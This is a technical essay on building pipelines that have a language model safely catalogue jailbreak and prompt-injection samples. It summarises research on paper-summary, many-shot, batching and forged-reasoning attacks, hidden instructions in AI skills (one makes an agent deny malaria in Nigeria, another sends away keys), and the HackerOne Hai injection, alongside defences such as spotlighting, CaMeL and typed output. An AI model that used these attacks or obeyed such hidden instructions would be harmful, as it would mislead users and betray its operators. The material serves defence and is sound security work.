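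Grouping samples by the passage that triggered the refusal reduces the review work, because attackers tend to copy the same passages. A person can examine the passage once, and the pipeline can leave it out when it retries the rest of the group. The pipeline should still judge each file separately, since the same comment can appear above different code. Reviewers can start with files that ordinary detectors flagged or that somebody is about to install. Limiting how many reviews one submitter can trigger keeps a single account from filling the queue. Frichette recommends an alert for sudden rises in refusals, which would also warn the team that the flood may be cover for something else.

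While a file waits, the pipeline needs a rule for whether anyone may use it. Holding back new software is safer, but it lets an attacker delay legitimate software by getting trigger text into it, for example in a comment contributed to an open-source project. If the pipeline automatically labelled every refused file malicious, the attacker could get the project blocked outright, much as planted signatures make an antivirus scanner delete its owner's data. A refusal should therefore not count as a malicious verdict either, and a person should review each held file by a set deadline.

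## When reading jailbreak material weakens the reader's safeguards

A reader can fail by refusing too much or by answering too readily. Several research teams have found that models answer forbidden requests more often after reading research papers or example conversations, even when nothing in that material addresses the model. The reader in a pipeline that catalogues jailbreaks processes such material constantly.

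In these experiments, however, the researchers usually followed the jailbreak material with a harmful request, which a legitimate pipeline does not do. The risk to a reader that only catalogues the material therefore depends on whether a harmful request comes from another source.

### Safety papers as a way past safeguards

In *Paper Summary Attack*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) first compared papers from six fields. They had GPT-4o condense ten papers from each field, added a harmful question to each condensed paper, and asked four models to complete the text. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

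| Field of the papers | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.2 | 42.8 | 45.6 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 25.6 | 32.4 | 38.9 | 0 |
| Psychology | 18.9 | 47.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Biology | 16.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Geography | 14.1 | 62.3 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Safety of language models | 28 | 72.9 | 52.5 | 25.8 |

Safety papers worked best on every model. With only ten papers per field, the small lead over chemistry on Llama 3.1 may be chance, but the result for Claude is hard to dismiss.

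The team then tested 100 harmful questions on five models, using only safety papers. With papers about defences, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 98% on DeepSeek-R1. Papers about attacks never worked on Claude, but on GPT-4o they worked for 92% of the questions, compared with 43% for papers about defences. These rates are higher than the success rate of a single attempt, because each question got six attempts and one success was enough. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 44% per attempt would produce the 97%.

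Lin and colleagues think that models treat academic writing as authoritative, and that a paper's orderly structure creates a professional setting that makes a harmful question seem less suspicious. Safety papers also describe ways around safeguards in detail. One test supports the first explanation, since a paper's stated purpose evidently mattered as well as its content. The attack succeeded more often when the researchers told Llama 3.1 that papers about attacks were about defences, and less often when they told it that papers about defences were about attacks.

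Newer models have the same weakness. In *Into the Gray Zone*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a paper from an ordinary field made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests mostly in that field, such as questions about viruses after a virology paper. A single jailbreak paper had this effect across all eight kinds of harm tested. In their full attack, another model led the target through a conversation about a safety paper and then introduced the harmful request. The attack succeeded on 93% of requests with GPT-5.2 and on all of them with six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Again, the attacker had many tries. With only one version of the request per attempt, the rate on GPT-5.2 fell to 54%, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered every request.

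The effect may be less specific to safety papers than these results suggest. He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, report an attack that succeeded about 81% of the time on average against three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro). It worked about as well when they replaced the safety research in the context with research on other subjects. The attack has other components, so this finding doesn't refute the earlier comparisons, but a team should not assume that only its jailbreak papers need care.

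Filters have given limited protection. Llama Guard, a guardrail model, reduced the success rate of attacks using defence papers on Llama 3.1 only from 100% to 98%. Hung and colleagues wrote a filter policy specifically for their attack, but the attack still succeeded 61% of the time on the small model Qwen3-8B.

### Examples that a model continues

An older technique, many-shot jailbreaking, uses examples instead of scholarly framing. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled a model's context with invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful questions, and put a new harmful question at the end. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. If n is the number of examples and P the probability of a particular harmful answer, the results follow

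−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K,

where E is the average over many questions and C, α and K are constants fitted to the data. The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely. Suppose K is 0 and α is 0.5. Four times as many examples then halve the left side, which could raise a typical probability from about 2% to about 14%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of relation for Llama 3.1 8B.

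Larger models had a larger α, so they needed fewer examples. Safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not reduce α, so it only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude to answer questions about deception, but examples from a mixture of other subjects did. A large batch of collected jailbreaks would usually cover a mixture of subjects too.

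Results vary across recent models. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 128 examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful answers to 4% of requests, while GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3 Flash gave none. He and Li's attacks with 256 examples succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies used different models, requests and numbers of examples, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap in their results.

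The examples may not need to be harmful. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that context length mattered more than content on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Harmless questions and answers, and even meaningless filler text, weakened refusals. But in most of these tests the researchers also told the model to play a malicious role. With an ordinary instruction, refusals weakened mainly near the longest context tested, about 128,000 tokens. A pipeline that gives its reader one forum post at a time stays far below that length.

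### Without a harmful request

Bad examples can also affect a model's answers to harmless questions. In emergent misalignment, a model that has seen narrow bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first observed this in models trained on such examples, and Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples in the context could be enough. The effect is closer to a pipeline's situation because nobody has to ask for anything forbidden.

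Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether it matters how a model receives such text. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice about money or extreme sports, either as an assistant's earlier answers in a pattern to continue or as documents to consult. Then they asked it 64 questions, mostly about other things. The rate of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice came as earlier answers. When it came as documents, less than 1% of answers were misaligned.

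When the researchers told Gemini to continue the style of the documents containing financial advice, the rate rose from 0% to 68%. This effect came from the task, but it also depended on the model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave similar answers with or without that instruction.

There is evidence that cataloguing is much safer than the jailbreak results suggest. A reader that labels a sample treats it as a document. The Paper Summary Attack includes a similar step, in which GPT-4o condensed the safety papers for the attacker. Lin and colleagues mention no harmful output from that step, although they were not looking for any. Hung and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3-8B during their attack. While the conversation only discussed the safety paper, the activity resembled the pattern for harmless questions. It moved toward the pattern for harmful questions when the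 attacker introduced the harmful request.

The safer approach can still produce unsafe answers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had Gemini answer questions using a mixture of safe and harmful documents. When the instructions presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of its answers about finance and 2.6% of those about sports were unsafe, compared with 18.8% and 54.5% when it had to continue the documents' style. The questions asked for advice, and none of these teams measured whether a model that only classifies or summarises jailbreaks writes more harmful detail than its operator wanted. The risk from classifying or summarising alone is probably low, but this is an inference from related experiments.

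### One sample per call

Putting several samples into one prompt saves money because the operator's instructions appear only once, but it also lets one sample affect the others. In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, Yue and Yao (2025) hid an instruction in one question of a batch and tested whether it changed the answers to the rest. On average, it did so 63–97% of the time across seven models. Instructions that interfered with the reasoning reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics problems from 92% to 25%. One hostile post could corrupt the catalogue entries for other posts in its batch in the same way. Telling the model to treat each question separately reduced the attack's success rate to below 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but helped small models much less.

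Batching several questions into one prompt can weaken a model's refusals even without a hidden instruction. Kim, Kim and colleagues placed one harmful question among eleven harmless mathematics problems. GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had refused all 100 harmful questions when asked them alone, but answered 52%, 66% and 53% of them, respectively, in a batch. The batch prompt also forbade refusals and warnings, which probably explains part of the increase. The attack succeeded less often when a batch contained more harmful questions, so a batch made up entirely of jailbreaks may weaken refusals less than these figures suggest.

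In the same experiments, the guardrail model Llama Guard 4 flagged 92% of the harmful questions when it received them one at a time, 63% in batches of three and 27% in batches of nine. A team that screens samples in groups would therefore miss many harmful ones.

The safe choice is to process one sample per call, with a fresh context each time. A smaller batch is not a good compromise, because the attack's success rose steeply at small batch sizes and then levelled off. When the harmful question came second, GPT-5.3-Chat answered it 54% of the time in batches of seven and 52% in batches of twelve. Yue and Yao likewise found little difference between batches of five and ten.

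The extra cost of separate calls depends on the length of the samples. Suppose the operator's instructions take 1,000 tokens. For posts of 500 tokens, batches of ten would reduce the input per post from 1,500 tokens to 600, a saving of 60%. For papers of 10,000 tokens, the saving would be only about 8%, and the prompt would exceed 100,000 tokens. A team can still use a provider's discounted batch service by queuing each sample as a separate call, which keeps the samples in separate contexts.

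### Tasks that supply the missing request

The main danger returns when a pipeline has its reader write attacks. Security teams have good reasons to want variants of a jailbreak, such as testing whether a filter catches reworded copies, and the reader already has the original in its context. He and Li gave a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a description of their attack and had it build five independent versions. The agent never refused. Each version cost about $3, and on average they succeeded 72–75% of the time on the three commercial models.

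Reading jailbreak material can weaken the reader's safeguards, so a team can't rely on the reader to refuse a badly chosen task. The reader should not write variants of payloads or test cases. A team that needs them should produce them in a separate system built for that purpose and treat the results as new payloads. Requests to reconstruct a damaged jailbreak or give the exact steps for reproducing it also belong in that system, even though they sound like analysis.

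A sample can also contain its own request. A copy of the Paper Summary Attack, for example, includes both the scholarly text and the harmful question. The operator has asked only for a label, but the reader may also answer the question. In that case the sample works as a prompt injection, and the scholarly text may make the reader more likely to comply.

A summary that gives detailed steps when the operator asked for one sentence is a likely sign that the reader's safeguards have weakened. The reader might also fill in a part the original author removed, or fix a mistake that kept a payload from working. To catch such additions, a pipeline can require a quotation from the sample for every technical detail and use ordinary software to check that the sample contains it. This check would not catch harmful detail copied from the sample, which is a separate problem for any catalogue that publishes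 its records. A strict length limit helps reduce both added and copied detail, and typed output leaves little room for either.

Many collected jailbreaks are saved conversations in which an assistant gives harmful answers. The pipeline should also insert each conversation as a single quoted document, never as earlier turns of the reader's own conversation, because the harmful answers would then become examples for the reader to continue. Liu and colleagues also tested a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence. Instructions to continue the harmful style produced misaligned answers 40–56% of the time without the message, but with it they found none in 105 answers in each of four tests. They did not try attacks designed to overcome the message, so the pipeline still needs the other precautions.

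Shorter extracts may reduce the risk further. Hung and colleagues got more harmful answers when they supplied a full paper than when they supplied only its abstract. The abstract may be enough to assign a research paper's subject, but a reader that sees only the abstract can't rule out a payload in the rest of the paper.

Operators often show a reader a few finished entries so that it copies their format. Those examples should contain labels and brief descriptions, without harmful answers. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a defence that uses the same tendency to imitate by adding one fixed example of a refusal after the input. When the reader is cataloguing attacks, that example could encourage it to refuse samples it should label. A correctly finished entry in the same place might work better, but a team would have to test that on its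 own reader.

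## Collecting, storing and cleaning samples before a model reads them

A pipeline should give the model one sample per call, but it can first expose hidden characters, cut padding and mark where the sample begins and ends. Each change also removes something an analyst may need later, so the pipeline has to keep both an evidence copy, which preserves the sample's exact bytes, and a reading copy, which is cleaned and marked for the model.

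### Text that reviewers do not see

A person and a model can open the same file and read different texts. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) measures how often attackers exploit this in skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular job. VirusTotal classified 6,637 of 35,878 submitted skills as malicious. Of those, 62% contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language.

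Most of the malicious skills hide nothing, so anyone who reads the files can find the instruction. The other 90, or 1.4%, use one of three techniques:

| Technique | Skills | Why a reviewer misses the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 56 | The file seems to end 78 to 825 lines before the instruction |
| HTML comment | 28 | GitHub, skill marketplaces and editor previews do not display comments |
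| Invisible Unicode characters | 6 | The characters do not show on screen, or they split up words that a filter searches for |

One skill that looks up health statistics contains 733 blank lines followed by a last line that makes the agent report that Nigeria has no malaria. Another skill is supposed to check an agent's files for hidden Unicode text, but its title and headings contain 888 invisible characters that encode a 111-character instruction.

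These counts are lower bounds, because VirusTotal counted a skill only if its pipeline had flagged the hidden text itself as malicious. Some of the six skills with invisible characters are only demonstrations. Attackers evidently rarely hide their instructions, but the checks are easy to run.

Invisible text has misled a tool that does much the same job as a cataloguing reader. HackerOne runs a platform where researchers report security flaws for payment, and more severe flaws earn more. Its AI assistant, Hai, helps to assess the reports. In February 2024, according to the AI-security company Gray Swan, two researchers known as Hacktus and rez0 showed that invisible characters in a report could steer Hai. Matthews (2024), in *Discovering an Invisible Prompt Injection in HackerOne's GenAI*, describes their mock report, which looked normal to a human reader. It covered a common website flaw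 that would normally rate as medium, but Hai rated it critical, recommended the highest reward and argued aggressively on the researcher's behalf.

HackerOne responded by instructing Hai to be more cautious with text meant to change how it works. Matthews, whose company employs one of the researchers, recommends filtering out all non-ASCII characters, meaning everything beyond basic English letters, digits and punctuation. This filter would have stopped the attack, but it would also prevent a catalogue from recording jailbreaks written in Chinese or Arabic. According to HackerOne's documentation, a person must now approve any severity change that Hai suggests. This limits the damage, but that person may rely on Hai's argument without seeing the text that prompted it.

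A pipeline can't count on the model's maker to remove invisible characters. *Amp Code*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that only OpenAI seemed to have dealt with the problem in its models or API. *Scary Agent Skills*, another post on the blog, describes a test in which the blogger added an invisible instruction to an existing skill and Claude followed it. Jailbreak collectors may also pick up such text by accident. Robust Intelligence (2024) warned that people who copy prompts from sharing sites could copy invisible instructions with them.

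### The order of intake

The pipeline saves the evidence copy before any other program interprets the file. It stores the bytes under their hash, as a malware laboratory does, and records where and when it collected them. For a web page, the evidence copy is the page as the server sent it, because text copied from a browser window omits HTML comments. Later stages should not have permission to change the evidence copy.

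Next, a parser extracts the text. It runs in isolation, with few privileges and no network connection, and should list whatever it could not read. ESET warns that a pipeline might parse only part of an awkwardly structured file, and that attackers could use custom file types that only their own tools can open.

The third step uses the hashes to remove duplicates, though the catalogue should still record every place a file appeared. Grouping near-duplicates saves analysts time, but the pipeline should still read each one. VirusTotal found a malicious checklist with a hidden command that downloads and runs a program from an outside server. Two other copies had the same visible text, but their hidden command pointed to an address on the user's own computer, so they were probably test versions. Software that compared only the visible text would have merged all three.

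Fixed rules come next, such as YARA rules and prompt-pattern rules, which look for wording typical of injections. They should run on both the raw text and a normalised copy with invisible characters removed. VirusTotal describes a skill with 79 invisible spaces in the paragraph that tells the agent to send away secret keys. A search for the obvious phrases finds nothing until those spaces are removed. Rules that look for the invisible characters themselves need the raw text.

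Rules can also flag harmless files, so a team has to test them on some. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) describes a rule for sandbox reports that looked for Windows system programs with an unexpected parent (the program that started them). The first version matched 19 of 43 clean files because the sandbox recorded one program's parent differently than the rule's writers expected, so they removed that program from the rule. Another rule missed a malicious script because one sandbox wrote file paths with doubled backslashes. Rules for prompts can fail in the same way if nobody checks the format of the parser's output.

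Simple keyword rules cannot always identify malicious skills. VirusTotal gives no count of skills that tell an agent to keep its actions secret, because words such as "silently" also occur in legitimate skills. The pipeline should therefore catalogue a match as evidence, not as proof that a skill is malicious.

The pipeline makes the reading copy only after the rules have run. By then, the rules have produced a record without using a model and have flagged the passages that need special treatment. The software should log each change it makes, along with its own version number, so that anyone can rebuild the reading copy from the evidence copy.

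### What each cleaning step changes

Suppose the pipeline collects a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The word "lentils" has an invisible character in the middle. A comment in the page's source contains an instruction to file the recipe under cakes. 400 blank lines separate the last line of the recipe from the rest. The page is harmless, but it contains all three techniques in VirusTotal's count. The table treats each cleaning step separately, and a pipeline would not use all of them on one sample.

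| Step | What the reading copy contains | What it no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Expose invisible characters | "len[invisible character]tils" | The word as a visitor sees it |
| Compare with the visible page | The request about cakes, in a separate field for hidden text | Where on the page the request stood |
| Limit length | "[400 blank lines removed]" | Whether the lines were empty or full of spaces |
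| Mark boundaries | A random code before and after the text | Nothing, as long as the marks stay outside the text |
| Encode the text | "Fvzzre gur yragvyf" for "Simmer the lentils" | Words that a person can read directly |
| Mask known triggers | "[request about the recipe's category]" | The wording of the request |

Exposing invisible characters is better than deleting them, because some have legitimate uses. Persian spelling needs one of them, and others join several emoji into one. VirusTotal advises removing zero-width characters and either decoding or rejecting tag characters, which are invisible counterparts of ordinary letters. A pipeline that catalogues attacks should decode tag characters, since rejecting the sample would lose the attack. But decoding turns a hidden instruction into a plain one, which might influence a model that would have overlooked it. One solution is to tell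 the model in the main call only that the sample contains hidden text, and to examine the decoded text in a separate call.

To compare the extracted text with what a person sees, the software opens the page in an isolated browser, takes a screenshot, and reads its text with optical character recognition (OCR). Text found only in the extraction was hidden from visitors, while text found only in the screenshot may be part of an image, which the parser missed. OCR makes mistakes, and legitimate pages also contain hidden text, such as collapsed menus and descriptions for blind users. A difference therefore justifies a closer look but isn't proof of an attack on its own.

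Cutting off the end of a long sample is risky because 56 of the skills put their instruction there. It is safer to shorten long runs of blank or repeated lines, then split the rest into overlapping parts and send each to the model in a separate call. This takes more calls, and the model may miss an attack that makes sense only when two distant parts are read together.

Encoding the whole text of a sample is hard to justify as a routine step. It makes an instruction look less like one, but the model has to decode the text to classify it, which exposes the model to the instruction anyway. Weaker models also make more decoding mistakes, so the pipeline may lose accuracy on every harmless sample in exchange for uncertain protection against a few hostile ones.

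Masking works well for some material. The software can replace a weapons request in a script's comment with a short description, and the reader can still judge the code. But in a collected jailbreak, the forbidden request is part of what the reader has to classify, and masking would remove it. Attackers could also use automatic masking to hide malicious code. ESET suggests that they could disguise the code as confidential information, and a pipeline that masks passwords and personal data before calling an outside model might then remove it.

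The catalogue needs the original for all the details in the table's last column. In the skill that falsified malaria figures, for example, all but one of the 733 blank lines were full of spaces. The spaces may mean nothing, but if an analyst later suspects that such lines carry a code, the evidence copy is the only place to check. A team can also check the reader's quotations against the originals and run better rules on them later.

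### Safe links and rebuilt documents

Security teams have long made dangerous material safe to handle by changing its form, most commonly by rewriting links. An analyst writes hxxps://example[.]com instead of the working address so that programs don't make it clickable and nobody opens it by accident. Practice varies even within one publication. VirusTotal's blog puts brackets in the address of a criminal control panel but prints the addresses from several malicious skills unchanged.

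Rewriting a link stops a browser from opening it because a browser needs an address in exactly the right form. A model can still recognise the rewritten address and may even restore it in a summary, so ordinary software should also rewrite links in the model's output. Link rewriting doesn't affect the many payloads that contain no link, such as a sentence telling the model to call a file harmless.

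Dangerzone, an open-source tool from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, opens a suspicious document in a sandbox, converts each page into an image, and builds a new PDF from the images. The images contain only pixels, so a program hidden in the original isn't carried over, and the new document is much safer to open. Users who want searchable text can restore it with OCR.

The method preserves what a person would see on the page, including any visible sentence addressed to a model. OCR would copy that sentence into the new document, and a model that accepts images can read it without OCR.

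Rebuilding a file removes HTML comments and invisible characters, which could produce a false verdict. An agent that loads a skill reads the raw file, so a model that judged only the rebuilt version would miss the same hidden instructions as a human reviewer and might label a malicious skill benign. In a cataloguing pipeline, the rebuilt version is most useful as the visible text to compare with the raw file.

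### Marking the sample as data

Fetterman advises teams to build tools that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Teams usually try to do this by marking the text, an approach Microsoft researchers named "spotlighting" in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In its simplest form, the software puts special symbols before and after the document, and the operator's prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything between them. A second form, datamarking, repeats a special symbol throughout the document.

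Boundary symbols fail if the attacker can predict and forge them, so the software should choose a new random code for each call and check that the sample does not contain it. The attacker can still imitate a boundary without matching it exactly. When Pandey and Bhujang used tags and a warning, forged structure still corrupted most summaries.

Datamarking seems to work mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, rather than by marking text as data, as its name suggests. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a mark every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails given to an assistant. It made the model less likely to follow injections and mostly preserved the quality of summaries. The team varied the settings and traced most of the effect to the broken-up tokens, so they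 expected the defence to work poorly for attacks in some languages.

If that is right, datamarking makes familiar attack wording less effective without helping the model reliably tell where the text came from. It would then do little against a cover story, which needs no trigger phrase. It also puts marks inside every quotation the reader copies, and the software has to remove them before checking the quotation against the original. Boundary codes are worth using because they add almost no overhead. Datamarking needs testing on the team's own reader before the team relies on it.

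### Rewriting text in a different style

Models may respond to marks so unreliably because they judge who is speaking partly by how the text sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this by forging a model's reasoning. Many recent models write working notes before they answer, and developers train them to trust those notes. The researchers had another model write fake notes in the target's usual style that justified a forbidden request, then put these notes in the user's message.

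On 313 harmful requests, the six target models complied at most 4% of the time with plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With forged notes, the success rate was between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

When a model rephrased the forged notes, keeping the argument but removing the target's characteristic wording, their success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

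They also looked inside the models. They placed identical web text inside the tags for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Then they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. For a token t with internal activity hₜ, the probe gives

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ),

the probability that the model represents the token as part of its own reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. Yet when the researchers took genuine reasoning from a conversation and put it inside user tags, its average CoTness was 85%, the same as with the correct tags. Forged notes averaged 79% in the attacks, and 29% after rephrasing.

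The same confusion affects instructions hidden in web pages, which are closer to what a cataloguing pipeline collects. Across four models, text written in a user's style registered as user text with 76–88% probability even inside tool tags. The researchers then hid one fixed command to steal a file in web pages and varied only the text around it. Some versions stated that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most.

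Ye and colleagues rephrased the notes to find out why the attack worked, and did not test rephrasing as a defence, so their results do not show that a pipeline should rephrase every sample before the reader sees it. They knew which passage was forged and which style to remove, information a pipeline does not have. They did not consider rephrasing suitable for studying ordinary injected commands, because users have no uniform style to remove. An attacker who expected the rephrasing could also adapt to it.

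Rephrasing would be even less useful against a cover story, because it preserves the argument that makes the story deceptive. It also requires another model to read the payload, and that model might follow the payload's instructions. The reader can't quote the attacker's words from a rephrased sample, and rephrasing may have removed the imitation of a model's reasoning that the catalogue was supposed to record.

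Rephrasing seems reasonable as a limited check, for samples that a rule or a person suspects of imitating a model's reasoning. The pipeline can have one reader judge the original and another judge the rephrased copy, in separate calls. If the two disagree, a person should look at the sample. Nobody has measured how well this works.

Two simpler measures need no rewriting model. Fixed rules can flag passages presented as coming from the user or the operator, including imitations of chat headings. The software that builds the prompt can also insert any copy of the model's role markers in a sample as ordinary characters, so that it cannot open a real turn in the conversation. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the imitation may still have some influence on the model as plain text.

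A team that runs an open-weight reader can also monitor the model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues suggest that a probe could raise an alarm before the model writes anything, if it detects that the model is treating text from a sample as the user's words or the model's own reasoning. They leave this as an open question, and they built their probes only for models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A pipeline that reads samples through a company's API can't access that activity, so it has to rely on checking the text and limiting what the reader can do.

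## Separating the reader from anything that can act

Cleaning and marking a sample can make an attack on the reader less likely to work, but neither makes a model reliably ignore instructions in the text it reads. A careful designer therefore assumes that some samples will take complete control of the reader, and builds the pipeline so that a hijacked reader can do no more than return a wrong answer about the one sample it was reading.

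### The isolated reader

The reader is a single call to a language model, which receives the operator's instructions and the reading copy of one sample. It has no tools, so it cannot run a program, open a file, query the catalogue or fetch anything from the network. Its context contains no passwords or keys for an attacker to extract. The program that calls the model may need a key for the provider's API, but that key never enters the prompt. The reader must keep no memory of earlier samples, so the operator has to switch off any feature that saves notes or past conversations. It returns typed output, and the pipeline then discards the context.

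Ordinary code checks the output before anything else uses it. The output must consist of exactly the expected fields, each with a permitted value. Many providers can force a model's answer into a given format, but the code should check it anyway, because someone may forget to enable that setting on a fallback model. If the check fails, the code records "no verdict". It should not ask another model to repair the answer, since the faulty part may be text from the attacker.

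Free-text fields can undo this design. A field for "other (please describe)" or for the reader's reasons lets the reader pass on a whole paragraph. Working notes that a model writes before it answers create the same problem, so the code has to keep them away from later models. The code, not the reader, should also attach the sample's hash to the verdict. Otherwise, an attacker could use a hijacked reader to file a verdict under someone else's program.

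David C passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The author of a collected jailbreak is usually an anonymous stranger, so under that rule the model reading it should not have the team's passwords or be able to edit the catalogue.

### From two models to CaMeL

The isolated reader is half of an older design for an assistant that could read untrusted email and also act on its user's behalf. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

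Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email from the controller, which fetches it, stores it under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the resulting summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the user when the privileged model requests that. The privileged model directs every step without receiving the text of the email or the summary.

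Willison allowed one exception, which is important for cataloguing. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then safely show it to the privileged model. He still called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it.

It also has a flaw that a team at Google DeepMind found, according to *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then carries out its plan correctly but sends the document to the attacker.

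CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. These labels are called capabilities. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Bob's supposed address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted and can block the email or ask the user first.

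*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee as control-flow integrity. A system has this property if it only follows a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which of the plan's branches the program takes, but cannot add a new one.

The guarantee has a major drawback. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on everyday tasks in banking, travel and workplace chat. It also attacked CaMeL with injections that another model rewrote up to six times, given only the success rate after each attempt. All figures in the table are percentages.

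| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agents completed between a third and three-fifths fewer tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the loss outweighed the benefit, at least against these attacks, since few of them worked on the undefended model. All five models are small and cheap, and CaMeL requires them to write correct programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their own extension of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones.

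CaMeL can also use far more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested it on agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, and reports that on 17 tasks the models' output grew from 13,120 tokens to 456,105, about 35 times as much. Much of this came from the planning model, which had to write long plans covering every situation the agent might meet.

Even when CaMeL works as intended, an injection can make the quarantined model write a false summary, such as that a dangerous email is harmless, and CaMeL will deliver that summary to the right person. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. If the policies require approval too often, users may start to approve everything.

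### A plan that never changes

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* turns these ideas into a set of simpler designs for particular jobs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns:

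| Pattern | How it limits hostile text | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its plan before reading any data | What goes into a planned step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document, and a later step combines the restricted results | The result for its own document |
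| Dual model | The model with tools handles results only by name | The content of those results |
| Code then execute | The plan is a program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Whatever the model produced from the request before the removal |

Map-reduce fits a catalogue best. In one of their examples, an employer ranks job applicants. A separate call reads each CV and returns only scores or fixed facts, such as years of experience, and the software then ranks the results. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV may raise that CV's own score, but cannot make the software reject everyone who worked for a rival company. In the same way, a hostile sample can corrupt its own entry but not other entries.

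In ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss how much each pattern reduces usefulness, but they do not measure the reduction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that 34 of 41 defences cannot handle tasks in which the agent must do what an outside text, such as a configuration file, specifies.

A cataloguing pipeline largely avoids this overhead, because it should never take instructions from a sample. The steps are the same for every sample, so a programmer can write them once in ordinary code. The pipeline then needs no privileged model, so it avoids both the long plans that cause CaMeL's overhead and the mistakes models make when writing them. If a label should affect what happens next, for example by sending severe cases to a person, the code can choose between routes the programmer has already written.

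### Measured results for typed output

Typed output has done well in tests when the task does not depend on prose. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents in which a quarantined model could pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They compared each with an ordinary agent that read the untrusted text directly.

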